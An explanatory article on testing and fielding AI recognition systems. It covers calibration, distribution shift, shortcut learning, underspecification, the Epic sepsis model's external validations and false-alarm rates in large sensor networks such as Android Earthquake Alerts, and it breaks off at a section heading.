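# Moving AI from research prototype to operational use: reliability testing, hardening against attack, and scale

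## What separates a research prototype from an operational system?

An AI research prototype is a model that its developers have trained and scored on data they gathered beforehand. An operational system runs such a model on live data from sensors or users for months or years, and people act on its output. Moving from one to the other takes testing, measurement, maintenance and protection against interference. These methods are most mature for recognition systems, which detect objects or events in images, radar returns, sound and other sensor data.

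In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program started with a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then switched it to a second sensor, which had to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the new data the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, but its confidence in its answers was 90%. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

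The 90% was the model's confidence, but the headline, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) also carried, makes it easy to mistake for an earlier success rate that fell to 25% in the field. A later retelling in Air Force Times attributes the 25% to "real conditions", but Simpson was describing an experiment. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the drop can't be attributed to the angle alone, and the published account doesn't say how many images were used. This is a single anecdote, and an old one for this field, but it shows two separate faults: the model performed badly on the new data, and its confidence did not reflect this.

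The second fault is poor calibration, which means that the model's stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. A recognition model usually attaches a confidence score to each answer. If the model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers with a score of 90% are correct. Testers check this by grouping answers by score and counting the correct ones in each group. Calibration matters because people and software use the score to decide what to do next, for instance to send images with low scores to an analyst. In Simpson's test, that rule would have missed most of the errors.

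### How developers score a model

Most recognition models are trained by supervised learning. Developers collect examples, people label each with the correct answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal coefficients until its outputs fit the labels. A vision model can have hundreds of millions of coefficients. The algorithm adjusts them only to improve an objective function, a number the developers choose to represent good performance.

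Before training, the developers set aside part of the data as a held-out test set. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the usual share as 10 to 30%. The developers train and tune the model on the rest, then run it on the held-out examples and publish the score. Because those examples played no part in training, a good score is evidence that the model has learned something more general than the training examples.

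A model's test score carries over to the field only if future inputs come from the same source as the test examples, with the same objects, backgrounds, sensors and weather in the same proportions. Splitting a dataset at random ensures that the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, but it does not ensure that field inputs will.

If a model gets 9,500 of 10,000 held-out images right, its accuracy is 95%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points under standard sampling theory. That margin accounts only for chance in which images ended up in the test set. If all 10,000 came from an oblique sensor, neither the score nor the margin measures how well the model would do on images from a near-vertical one. Such a difference between test data and field data is called distribution shift, and a new sensor, a new season or an enemy's new camouflage can cause it.

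The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) offers a partial answer. It allows the ordinary test dataset to come from the same population as the training data, but adds an independent dataset that developers never see. The independent dataset shares no examples with the others and includes cases chosen to differ from the training data. Simpson's second sensor served much the same purpose.

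### Counting right and wrong answers

A single score also doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. For example, a hypothetical detector might examine 10,000 images, of which 100 show a missile launcher.

| | Launcher present | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The later sections use four figures that come out of this table:

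- The base rate is how often the thing sought occurs among everything examined: 100 in 10,000, or 1%.
- The detection rate, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of real launchers that set off an alarm: 90 in 100, or 90%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of launcher-free images that set off an alarm: 99 in 9,900, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 90 in 189, or about 48%.

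The detector's accuracy, the share of all its answers that are correct, is 98.9%. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.0% but be worthless. The Department of Defense makes the same point in its guidebook with a terrorism-prediction model that is 99.99999% accurate but useless because it always answers "no attack".

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the model. With detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, it is

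precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

The same detector's precision rises from 48% to 99% on a research dataset in which half the images show a launcher. Researchers often build datasets with plenty of examples of what they want to detect, so precision measured in the laboratory can be badly misleading even when the images look just like those in the field.

A detector raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more launchers but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The right setting depends on how serious a miss and a false alarm each are for the user, which the dataset doesn't show.

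### Reliability, robustness and two kinds of testing

None of these figures measures reliability. Reliability is the probability that a system does its required job under stated conditions for a stated time or number of uses. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a similar international definition: the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval under given conditions. Anyone claiming reliability therefore has to specify the job, the conditions and how long the system must keep working. A held-out score doesn't specify a length of time and usually doesn't specify the conditions.

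A system's operating conditions are the places, weather, sensors, users and opponents for which its owner declares it fit. Robustness, which is distinct from reliability, is how well performance holds when inputs or conditions differ from those in training. A model might be highly reliable at oblique angles in clear weather and have almost no robustness to anything else. That would be acceptable if its owner declared only those conditions and could keep the system inside them. The Department of Defense sets a stricter standard in its guidebook, defining robustness as avoiding unacceptably poor performance whatever the inputs.

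Armed forces traditionally test in two stages. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults and measure performance against the specification while the design can still change. In operational testing, typical users try the system in realistic conditions, and evaluators judge whether it is fit for its mission. US law defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". Research scoring resembles developmental testing, and an ordinary machine-learning paper includes very little that resembles operational testing.

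The Air Force has treated prototypes and operational systems as separate phases for aircraft, and an aircraft passes the first before it enters the second. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee's study of the Department of the Air Force, concludes that this process fails for AI. The committee is certain that a deployed model will encounter conditions absent from its training data, so testing has to continue after fielding.

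### Technology readiness levels

Programme managers usually describe how close a technology is to operational use with technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA devised in the 1970s. It is the most common measure of a technology's readiness for use in a product, according to *Technology Readiness Levels*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office. In the Department of Defense's version, level 1 means that researchers have observed the basic principles. By level 4, the parts work together in a laboratory. Level 7 requires a prototype in an operational environment, such as a test-bed aircraft. Level 8 requires a finished system that works under expected conditions, which developmental testing can show, and level 9 requires success under mission conditions, such as those of operational testing.

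Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, merged three AI readiness scales into one with nine levels. A model that beats its rivals on a public benchmark reaches only level 3. Level 5 requires real, representative data from the intended use. Level 7 requires a pilot or a shadow deployment, in which the model runs on live data but nobody acts on its output.

Several researchers doubt that the original scale suits AI at all. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that its designers had hardware in mind. Mechanical systems tend to fail in predictable and repeatable ways, so a successful demonstration is good evidence of how they will perform in later use. A model's failures depend on context, and one field demonstration may miss them. A model could therefore reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.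 The scale also does not assess the quality of that data, whether operators can see why the model gave an answer, or whether they trust it. Nor does it account for drift, the change in a model's performance as real-world conditions diverge from the training data, which can make a system unready after it has passed.

Their alternative adds five criteria, and a system must reach a minimum on each:

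- alignment, meaning that its behaviour stays within commanders' goals, the law and the rules of engagement
- justified confidence, meaning test evidence from a wide range of scenarios
- governance, which covers oversight, version control, monitoring and a fallback
- data readiness, meaning that training and test data cover the mission
- human readiness, meaning that operators have the training to use the system and know its limits.

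A drone's vision model trained only on summer images would score low on data readiness for winter, no matter how well its demonstration flights went.

Levels 8 and 9 of the old scale already require a system to work in expected conditions and mission conditions, so an honest assessment seems likely to catch some of these problems. But the level is only a number, and an AI programme still has to spell out what the "expected conditions" are. Vasquez and colleagues draw a related lesson from earlier work for the European Commission. A narrow application can be at the top of the scale while a more general version of the same technology is still basic research, so a level means little until someone defines the scope.

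The case for the new framework is so far mostly conceptual. *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) applied an earlier version to hypothetical systems and found that those with high technology readiness often fell short on the AI criteria. This shows that the two scales measure different things, but not that programmes using the new one field better systems. Browne and Bailey also concede that "aligned enough" is partly a value judgement and that ratings of human readiness can be subjective.

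One of the five now has an official counterpart. In August 2025 the Pentagon announced a scale for whether people can use a technology safely and effectively (Department of Defense, *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels*, 2025), though it applies to all technology and not to AI in particular. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) also considers whether the institution receiving the system is ready, since it may lack the data-sharing agreements or human oversight that the model needs.

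### What a prototype usually lacks

Compared with a fielded system, a typical prototype lacks live inputs, users who did not build it, continuous operation, upkeep and an opponent.

Developers clean research data before training by correcting wrong labels, removing outliers and filling in missing values. Data from a live sensor still contains outliers, along with dropped frames and images taken through a dirty lens. The hardware may also differ. Engineers often compress a model to fit the computer on a vehicle or aircraft, and the compressed version can behave differently from the version that was originally tested.

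Developers know their model's weak spots and discount its answers accordingly, but a new operator doesn't know when to do this. Even a model with a good detection rate can fail in use if operators over-trust it or reject its advice outright. Browne and Bailey note that people have done both with military automation, depending on how designers presented it and what feedback it gave.

An error rate that looks low on a test set can also produce many errors when a system runs continuously. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a single camera taking one image per second of an empty scene produces 864 false alarms a day.

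Upkeep is perhaps the largest item, and the one a research budget is least likely to include. The National Academies committee describes a cycle in which the fielded system records its inputs and engineers find where performance has slipped, retrain the model, and test it on both old and new conditions. Many commercial tools for this assume a constant, fast network connection, which forward military units often lack. In 2023 the committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for developing, testing and sustaining AI. Vasquez and colleagues require upkeep for their top level, "proven", and rate a launched system with no monitoring for drift as only "qualified".

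Most research datasets also include no opponents trying to make the model fail. Once a system is fielded, an enemy, fraudster or smuggler may hide from it, feed it altered inputs or tamper with its training data. The Department of Defense's manual therefore requires that combat survivability tests of AI-enabled systems include attacks on the model and its data as well as on the surrounding equipment.

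## Why does a model that scores well on a research dataset fail in the field?

A model can fail in the field because of distribution shift, which means that the field data differs from the training data. The model may also have learned something other than what its developers intended. Testing on a random sample of the original data often can't reveal this, because the sample contains the same misleading patterns as the training data.

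### Three kinds of distribution shift

Call the input *x* and the correct answer *y*. A dataset is a sample from a joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*), which factors in two ways:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*|*x*) = *p*(*y*) × *p*(*x*|*y*).

Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, uses four terms to separate three kinds of shift. The term *p*(*x*) describes which inputs occur and how often, and *p*(*y*) is how common each answer is. The term *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability of each answer given a particular input, and *p*(*x*|*y*) describes the inputs that share an answer, such as all the ways a missile launcher can look.

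In covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes but *p*(*y*|*x*) does not. A new camera or accent changes the input, while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Piratla cites speech recognisers that got 4% of words wrong for American English and between 11% and 55% for Indian English. Another example is an object detector whose average precision on a sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1 as the viewing angle changed. The second sensor in the Air Force test probably caused mostly this kind of shift.

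In label shift, *p*(*y*) changes but *p*(*x*|*y*) does not. For example, launchers look the same as before but are rarer. This greatly reduces precision, as the detector example showed, and also ruins calibration. Suppose half the training images show a launcher, and the model correctly gives one image a 90% chance of showing one, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 field image in 100 shows a launcher, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 1/99. They fall to 1 to 11 (a probability of about 8%), but the model's output is still 90%. Engineers can correct this with arithmetic if they know the new base rate, but in a new theatre or hospital they often don't.

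In concept shift, *p*(*y*|*x*) itself changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. Medicine has many examples because doctors revise definitions and procedures. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one model on 198,494 patient encounters under three common definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's performance varied substantially with the definition. A monitor that checks only the inputs can't detect concept shift, because the inputs may look the same as before.

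### Shortcut learning

Under covariate shift, a model can do worse even though the correct answer for each input hasn't changed. According to Piratla, this happens because only some features of an input have a stable relationship with the answer. Other features just happen to correlate with the answer in the training data, and a model that depends on them fails when the correlation no longer holds. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

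Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the example of photographs in which cars appear in cities and birds appear in nature. A model can label most of them correctly from the background alone. A model that does this will score well on held-out photographs but mislabel a bird in a street.

The shortcut can also come from the people who collected the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. Doctors using the network to help make the diagnosis would not have drawn the ink yet.

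In a well-known story, a model meant to detect tanks learned to tell cloudy days from clear ones, because all the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days. Piratla repeats it as an anecdote, without naming a team or dataset, so it illustrates this kind of failure but isn't evidence of it.

The doctors who drew the ink may have known things that the image doesn't show, so a model has to use the ink to get the best possible test score, even though relying on it hurts performance in the field. With the birds, by contrast, a model that recognised shapes could score just as well as one that recognised backgrounds, and the data don't determine which of the two the developers will get.

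### Underspecification

In this second situation, called underspecification, many models score equally well on the test set but behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues introduce it with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate *β* and the average duration of infection *D*. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so early case counts can determine only that difference.

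For instance, *β* = 0.3 per day with *D* = 10 days and *β* = 0.4 with *D* = 5 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data identically. But the first predicts a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second about 15%. In the paper's simulations, parameter sets that fitted equally well gave peaks orders of magnitude apart, and the starting guess for *D* determined which forecast came out.

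A neural network has millions of unknowns instead of two. To find out whether this matters in practice, D'Amour and colleagues reran existing training pipelines with only trivial changes, usually to the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. They confirmed that the resulting models had nearly the same held-out score, then ran each one on stress tests, which used data that differed from the training data in some way that would matter in use.

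In one case study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large public set of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test images they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The drop in average accuracy, which affected every copy, is ordinary distribution shift. The wider spread between copies, more than 20 times that on ordinary images, comes from underspecification.

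Another case study, closer to a change of sensor, used ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training. The researchers tested them on 3,712 ordinary images and on 287 from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies varied more on the new camera, by an amount that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A test report based on the familiar cameras would not have warned a hospital buying either model about this difference. With so few images from the new camera and only ten copies, this is weaker evidence than the ImageNet result.

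A held-out score can't identify the better copy, because the copies' scores are almost the same and the small differences between them carry little information. Among the 50 ResNet copies, the correlation between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on each kind of corrupted image was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Teney and colleagues conclude more generally that developers can't use performance on the original source to select for performance elsewhere without some further assumption. Averaging the copies' answers doesn't reliably help either, because some copies perform badly in the new conditions.

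Developers have to bring in outside information, for instance by comparing candidate models on a camera that none of them trained on.

### WILDS: measured losses under realistic shifts

A model that withstands artificially corrupted photographs may still fail on a real change of place or equipment. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) therefore assembled *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. They trained standard models of the time and compared their performance on familiar and unfamiliar sources.

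| Dataset | Change | Measure | Familiar source | New source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife camera traps | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tissue slides | New hospital | Accuracy (%) | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Satellite images | Later years | Accuracy in worst region (%) | 48.6 | 32.3 |

F1 combines precision and detection rate in one number, and "macro" means that all 182 animal species count equally, however rare. In the camera-trap dataset, each camera has its own angle, lighting, vegetation and mix of animals. The tissue slides come from five hospitals, and earlier work suggests that most of the variation in such data comes from differences in how laboratories stain the tissue. The satellite model classified land use in images taken before 2013 and then in images from 2016 onwards.

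A lower score on new data might only mean that the new data are harder. For the satellite images, Koh and colleagues ruled this out by keeping the test images fixed and training a second model, which scored the 48.6%, on a mixture that included images from the later period. The comparisons for cameras and hospitals have no such control. Its absence probably matters little for the cameras, since the researchers divided hundreds of them at random, but the single new hospital might have had harder slides.

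Shifts can compound. In the satellite data, the accuracy gap between world regions appeared only when the images also came from later years, so a test of regions alone would have missed it.

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed to make models robust to a change of source. Most results were no better than those from ordinary training, and some were much worse. One of the methods, CORAL, penalises differences between sources in the network's internal features. It raised the camera-trap score from 31.0 to 32.8 but lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 70.3% to 59.5%.

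WILDS can't show how common such losses are, because its datasets were chosen for showing large ones. Several that showed little or no loss were left out, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations. The WILDS paper also reports weaker signs of underspecification than D'Amour and colleagues found. Excluding two datasets with small test groups, the standard deviation between retrained copies was 2.6 points on new sources and 2.0 on familiar ones. The paper tentatively attributes the weaker signs to training on several sources and selecting models using data from yet another, which is roughly the approach that follows from the underspecification argument.

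Both projects date from 2020, and their models are small and old by present standards.

### A field case: the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that many US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that regularly recalculates every patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Early treatment saves lives, and hundreds of hospitals began using the model. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters.

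In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, in which people who had not built it tested it on patients outside its training data. They examined nearly 40,000 hospitalisations at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria close to those of US health agencies and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

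Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the figure at the hospital was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert for 18% of hospitalisations but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of alerts were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis.

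Singh traced the discrepancy mainly to the labels. Epic had counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, and billing practices differ between hospitals and even between departments. It had also set the time of onset as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. In the notation above, Epic and the hospital had a different *y* for the same *x*. Singh called Epic's definition unsuitable for clinical use, but did not call its analysis wrong.

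Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It added that the alerts would probably have caught 183 patients, about 7% of the sepsis cases, whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The point about the threshold is fair for the number of alerts, but it doesn't explain the AUC, which summarises performance over all thresholds.

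The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a further study there that tested whether the model relied on a shortcut. The researchers took the scores that the model had already produced for 77,000 adults and recalculated the AUC with progressively earlier cut-offs. The AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole stay, 0.62 using only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 using only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Most of the model's apparent predictive ability came from tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already suspected sepsis, which served as a shortcut much like the ink around the skin lesions.

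Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different algorithm that hospitals could tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so it depends far less on clinicians having already suspected sepsis.

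Differences between sites remained. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, and the share of correct alerts ranged from 13% to 26%. Some of the improvement may also be overstated. The researchers' definition of sepsis requires an order for antibiotics and a culture, so it excludes untreated patients. Following Epic's guidance, they also excluded patients who became septic in the first hour before a blood count was available, which removed 30% of Michigan's cases.

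Because every site had tuned the model, this study can't show how much the tuning contributed. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the untuned version silently at three Boston-area hospitals and got an AUC of 0.86, well inside the range for the tuned sites. That suggests the redesign accounts for much of the model's performance, although these were not the same hospitals as the tuned sites.

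They also found that the figure depends heavily on what the evaluators count. The 0.86 uses one score per hospitalisation: the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This method ignores earlier false alarms for patients who later became septic. It also makes the model look better because patients without sepsis mostly go home within hours and have little time to set off an alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 from a comparable analysis of the tuned model, so tuning may matter more by this measure.

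As of August 2025, more than 100 health organisations were still using the original version.

### Have large pretrained models closed the gap?

One objection to the results from 2020 is that developers no longer train a model from scratch on one dataset. They take a large model that someone else has pretrained on hundreds of millions of examples or more and fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for the task. Because the pretraining data cover so many scenes, cameras and seasons, fewer inputs in the field should be unlike anything in the training data.

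In an early test of this idea, D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The corrupted images are the ordinary ones with each distortion applied at its strongest level. ObjectNet is a separate set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | BiT accuracy (%) |
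|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 86.2 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 55.5 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 | 46.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 52.0 |

BiT, a model pretrained on more data, lost much less to some kinds of image corruption. The loss from pixelation fell from 56 points to 31, and the loss from motion blur fell from 66 to 35. The loss from a change in brightness was almost the same, at 14 points compared with 15. BiT was also a bigger network, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more data from that of size.

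Underspecification persisted in thirty copies of BiT that started from the same pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. They varied less than the ResNet copies on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast, where the standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet.

Pretraining can also introduce hidden differences between models. In another experiment, the researchers pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. Their scores varied much more on stress tests built around misspellings, negation and similar difficulties, and models from the same pretraining run tended to perform similarly. A team that fine-tunes someone else's model can therefore inherit a weakness that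 doesn't show up on its own test set.

BiT and BERT are long out of date, so these percentages are not estimates for current models. The main finding, that broader pretraining brings large gains where the new conditions resemble something in the pretraining data, probably still holds. Teney and colleagues argue that scaling up data and networks alone can't produce robustness. Their argument is strongest for data from a single source, where no number of extra examples will separate the bird from the woods. They accept that varied data can separate them, and web-scale collections are varied. But those collections contain few images from a military radar or a particular factory's cameras, so a high score on public images is weak evidence of how a model will perform on such sensors. With 300 labelled images from the new sensor, a team can measure an accuracy of around 70% to within about 5 points.

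### More data or better-chosen data?

Collecting more data may help with unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't fix labels that measure the wrong thing. Epic had 405,000 encounters for its sepsis model, and another million with the same billing labels would only have trained the model to predict the same thing more precisely.

The satellite result in WILDS is a cleaner comparison because Koh and colleagues generally built their mixed training sets by replacing old examples with ones from the new conditions, which kept the total about the same. Accuracy in the worst region rose by 16 points. With the same approach, accuracy at finding wheat heads in photographs from unfamiliar countries rose from 49.6% to 63.3%.

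Results like these support spending a limited labelling budget on rare conditions and on those where mistakes do the most harm. A cheaper alternative is to give more weight to rare cases already in the dataset. Group DRO, one of the methods in WILDS, concentrates training on whichever group the model currently handles worst. It raised accuracy for the worst-served demographic group from 56% to 70% on a task of spotting abusive comments, but lowered the score on the camera traps from 31.0 to 23.9. This suggests that reweighting can help with cases that are rare in the training data but does little for conditions missing from it.

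A team can only choose data for conditions it has thought of. D'Amour and colleagues found that a model's results on one stress test were usually a poor guide to its results on another, so training on images of snow may not help a model handle a dirty lens. Broad data offers some protection against conditions nobody thought of. It probably makes sense for most teams to start from a broadly pretrained model, then spend their own labelling effort on the declared operating conditions, beginning with those where errors are most serious.

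Deliberately adding rare events to a training set also makes them more common there than in the field. This creates a label shift, and developers need to correct the model's confidence scores for it before anyone sets an alarm threshold.

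## What changes when one model watches millions of sensors in real time?

A model that checks a million sensors every second is usually looking for something that almost never happens. False alarms increase in proportion to the number of sensors, usually without a matching increase in the number of people who can check the alarms. Engineers can reduce the problem by checking sensors against one another, which works well unless something disturbs all of them at once.

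### How low must the false-alarm rate be?

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a million sensors making one decision a second make 86.4 billion decisions a day. If the model raises a false alarm once in every million decisions, that comes to 86,400 false alarms daily. Suppose that ten real events happen each day and the model detects 95% of them, or 9.5 on average. Then

precision = 9.5 / (9.5 + 86,400) ≈ 0.011%.

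Only about one alarm in 9,100 is real. An ordinary test would be unlikely to reveal this, because each sensor raises a false alarm only once every 12 days. A test on 100,000 images with no event in them would have about a 90% chance of producing no false alarms.

For half the alarms to be real, false alarms must also average 9.5 a day. The required false-alarm rate is 9.5 divided by 86.4 billion, or about 1 in 10 billion. Each sensor would raise one false alarm about every 290 years, and even measuring a rate that low would take a huge amount of event-free data.

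Raising the alarm threshold enough to make half the alarms real would cut the detection rate from 95% to about 48%, assuming the scores for events and non-events follow bell curves of equal width. The loss could be larger in practice because non-events sometimes produce extreme scores more often than a bell curve predicts.

The false alarms will also come in clusters. A camera model that mistakes a coat on a hook for a person will probably do so again a second later. Software can merge these repeated alarms into one incident, which may shorten the list considerably but won't remove one-off errors.

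### Requiring several sensors to agree

Many events affect several sensors, so a system can wait until enough of them trigger. Suppose there are 100 phones in a neighbourhood, and each has a probability *p* = 0.001 of triggering wrongly in any one-second window. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least *k* of *n* phones trigger wrongly together is

P = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed over *j* from *k* to *n*,

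where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* phones out of *n*. For 20 phones out of 100, this is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰, which in practice means never.

But a thunderstorm might shake all 100 phones in one window per million. Adding that possibility changes the result completely:

| Phones that must trigger | Probability of a false detection, independent errors only | Probability with storms included |
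|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 × 10⁻² | 9.5 × 10⁻² |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Beyond five phones, requiring more of them to agree makes almost no difference. This happens because of common-cause failure, the engineering term for one condition or flaw making many units fail together. Multiplying the error rates of separate sensors ignores this, and here it would give an answer that is wrong by a factor of more than 10³³.

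Requiring phones to agree still prevents most false detections. A million such phones would trigger falsely 86.4 million times a day. Divided into 10,000 groups of 100, with 20 phones needed for a detection, they would produce 864 false detections a day, all from storms. To reduce that number further, designers have to distinguish storms from earthquakes rather than require more phones to agree.

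One way to tell an earthquake from thunder is to look at the order in which phones trigger. The first waves of an earthquake travel through rock at roughly 6 km per second, while thunder travels through air at about 0.34 km per second. *A statistical approach for controlling the probability of false alarm* (2022) describes a test of whether phone triggers spread like a seismic wave. In simulations based on a phone network in Lima, Peru, only 0.8% of 1,000 false detections passed. But the simulated phones triggered at random times, so this result doesn't show how well the test would reject thunder, which also spreads outwards.

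Requiring phones to agree also makes the system miss some earthquakes and detect others later. If a weak earthquake triggers each phone with a probability of 20%, a rule that requires 20 of 100 phones to trigger will detect it only 54% of the time. A village with 15 phones could never meet that rule. Waiting for more phones leaves people less time to take cover.

### Android Earthquake Alerts

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses ordinary phones around the world as earthquake sensors. An earthquake sends out fast P-waves and slower, more damaging S-waves. A message over the internet travels faster than both, so once phones near the epicentre detect the shaking, Google can warn people farther away.

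*Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works. A phone takes part while it is plugged in and lying still. Software on the phone checks the accelerometer, the motion sensor also used to rotate the screen, for a sudden change like the arrival of an earthquake wave. If it finds one, the phone sends its acceleration data and approximate location to Google's servers. The servers search for an earthquake whose position, time and strength would explain the pattern of detections, and declare one when the match is good enough.

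If the estimated magnitude is above 4.5, the servers send two kinds of alert. "Take Action" goes to areas where they predict moderate or stronger shaking. It fills the screen and makes a loud sound even if the phone is set to "do not disturb". "Be Aware" goes to areas where they predict weak shaking. It is an ordinary notification that "do not disturb" can silence.

Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025) report in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (*Science*) that over three years the Android system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and sent alerts for about 60 of them. According to Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*, it had issued alerts on 1,279 occasions by March 2024, and three were false. This precision of 99.8% is impressive for such noisy sensors. Thunderstorms caused two of the false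 alarms, and an unrelated mass notification that made many phones vibrate caused the third. All three were common-cause failures, in which a single event affects many sensors at once.

This figure only measures whether an earthquake happened. Many of the alerts came too late to help. *Android phone network makes an effective early warning system for earthquakes* (Dumé, 2025) reports that about 1.56 million people answered a survey attached to the alerts between February 2023 and April 2024. Of those who answered, 85% had felt shaking, but only 36% said the alert came before the shaking. Respondents chose whether to answer, so the shares for everyone who received an alert might differ.

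Sending the right alert to the right people also depends on estimating an earthquake's magnitude within seconds. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that the median error of the system's first estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so the typical error in the size of the ground motion fell from a factor of about 3.2 to 1.8. But most earthquakes are moderate, so the median is almost unaffected by how the system handles the few enormous ones.

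#### The 2023 failure in Türkiye

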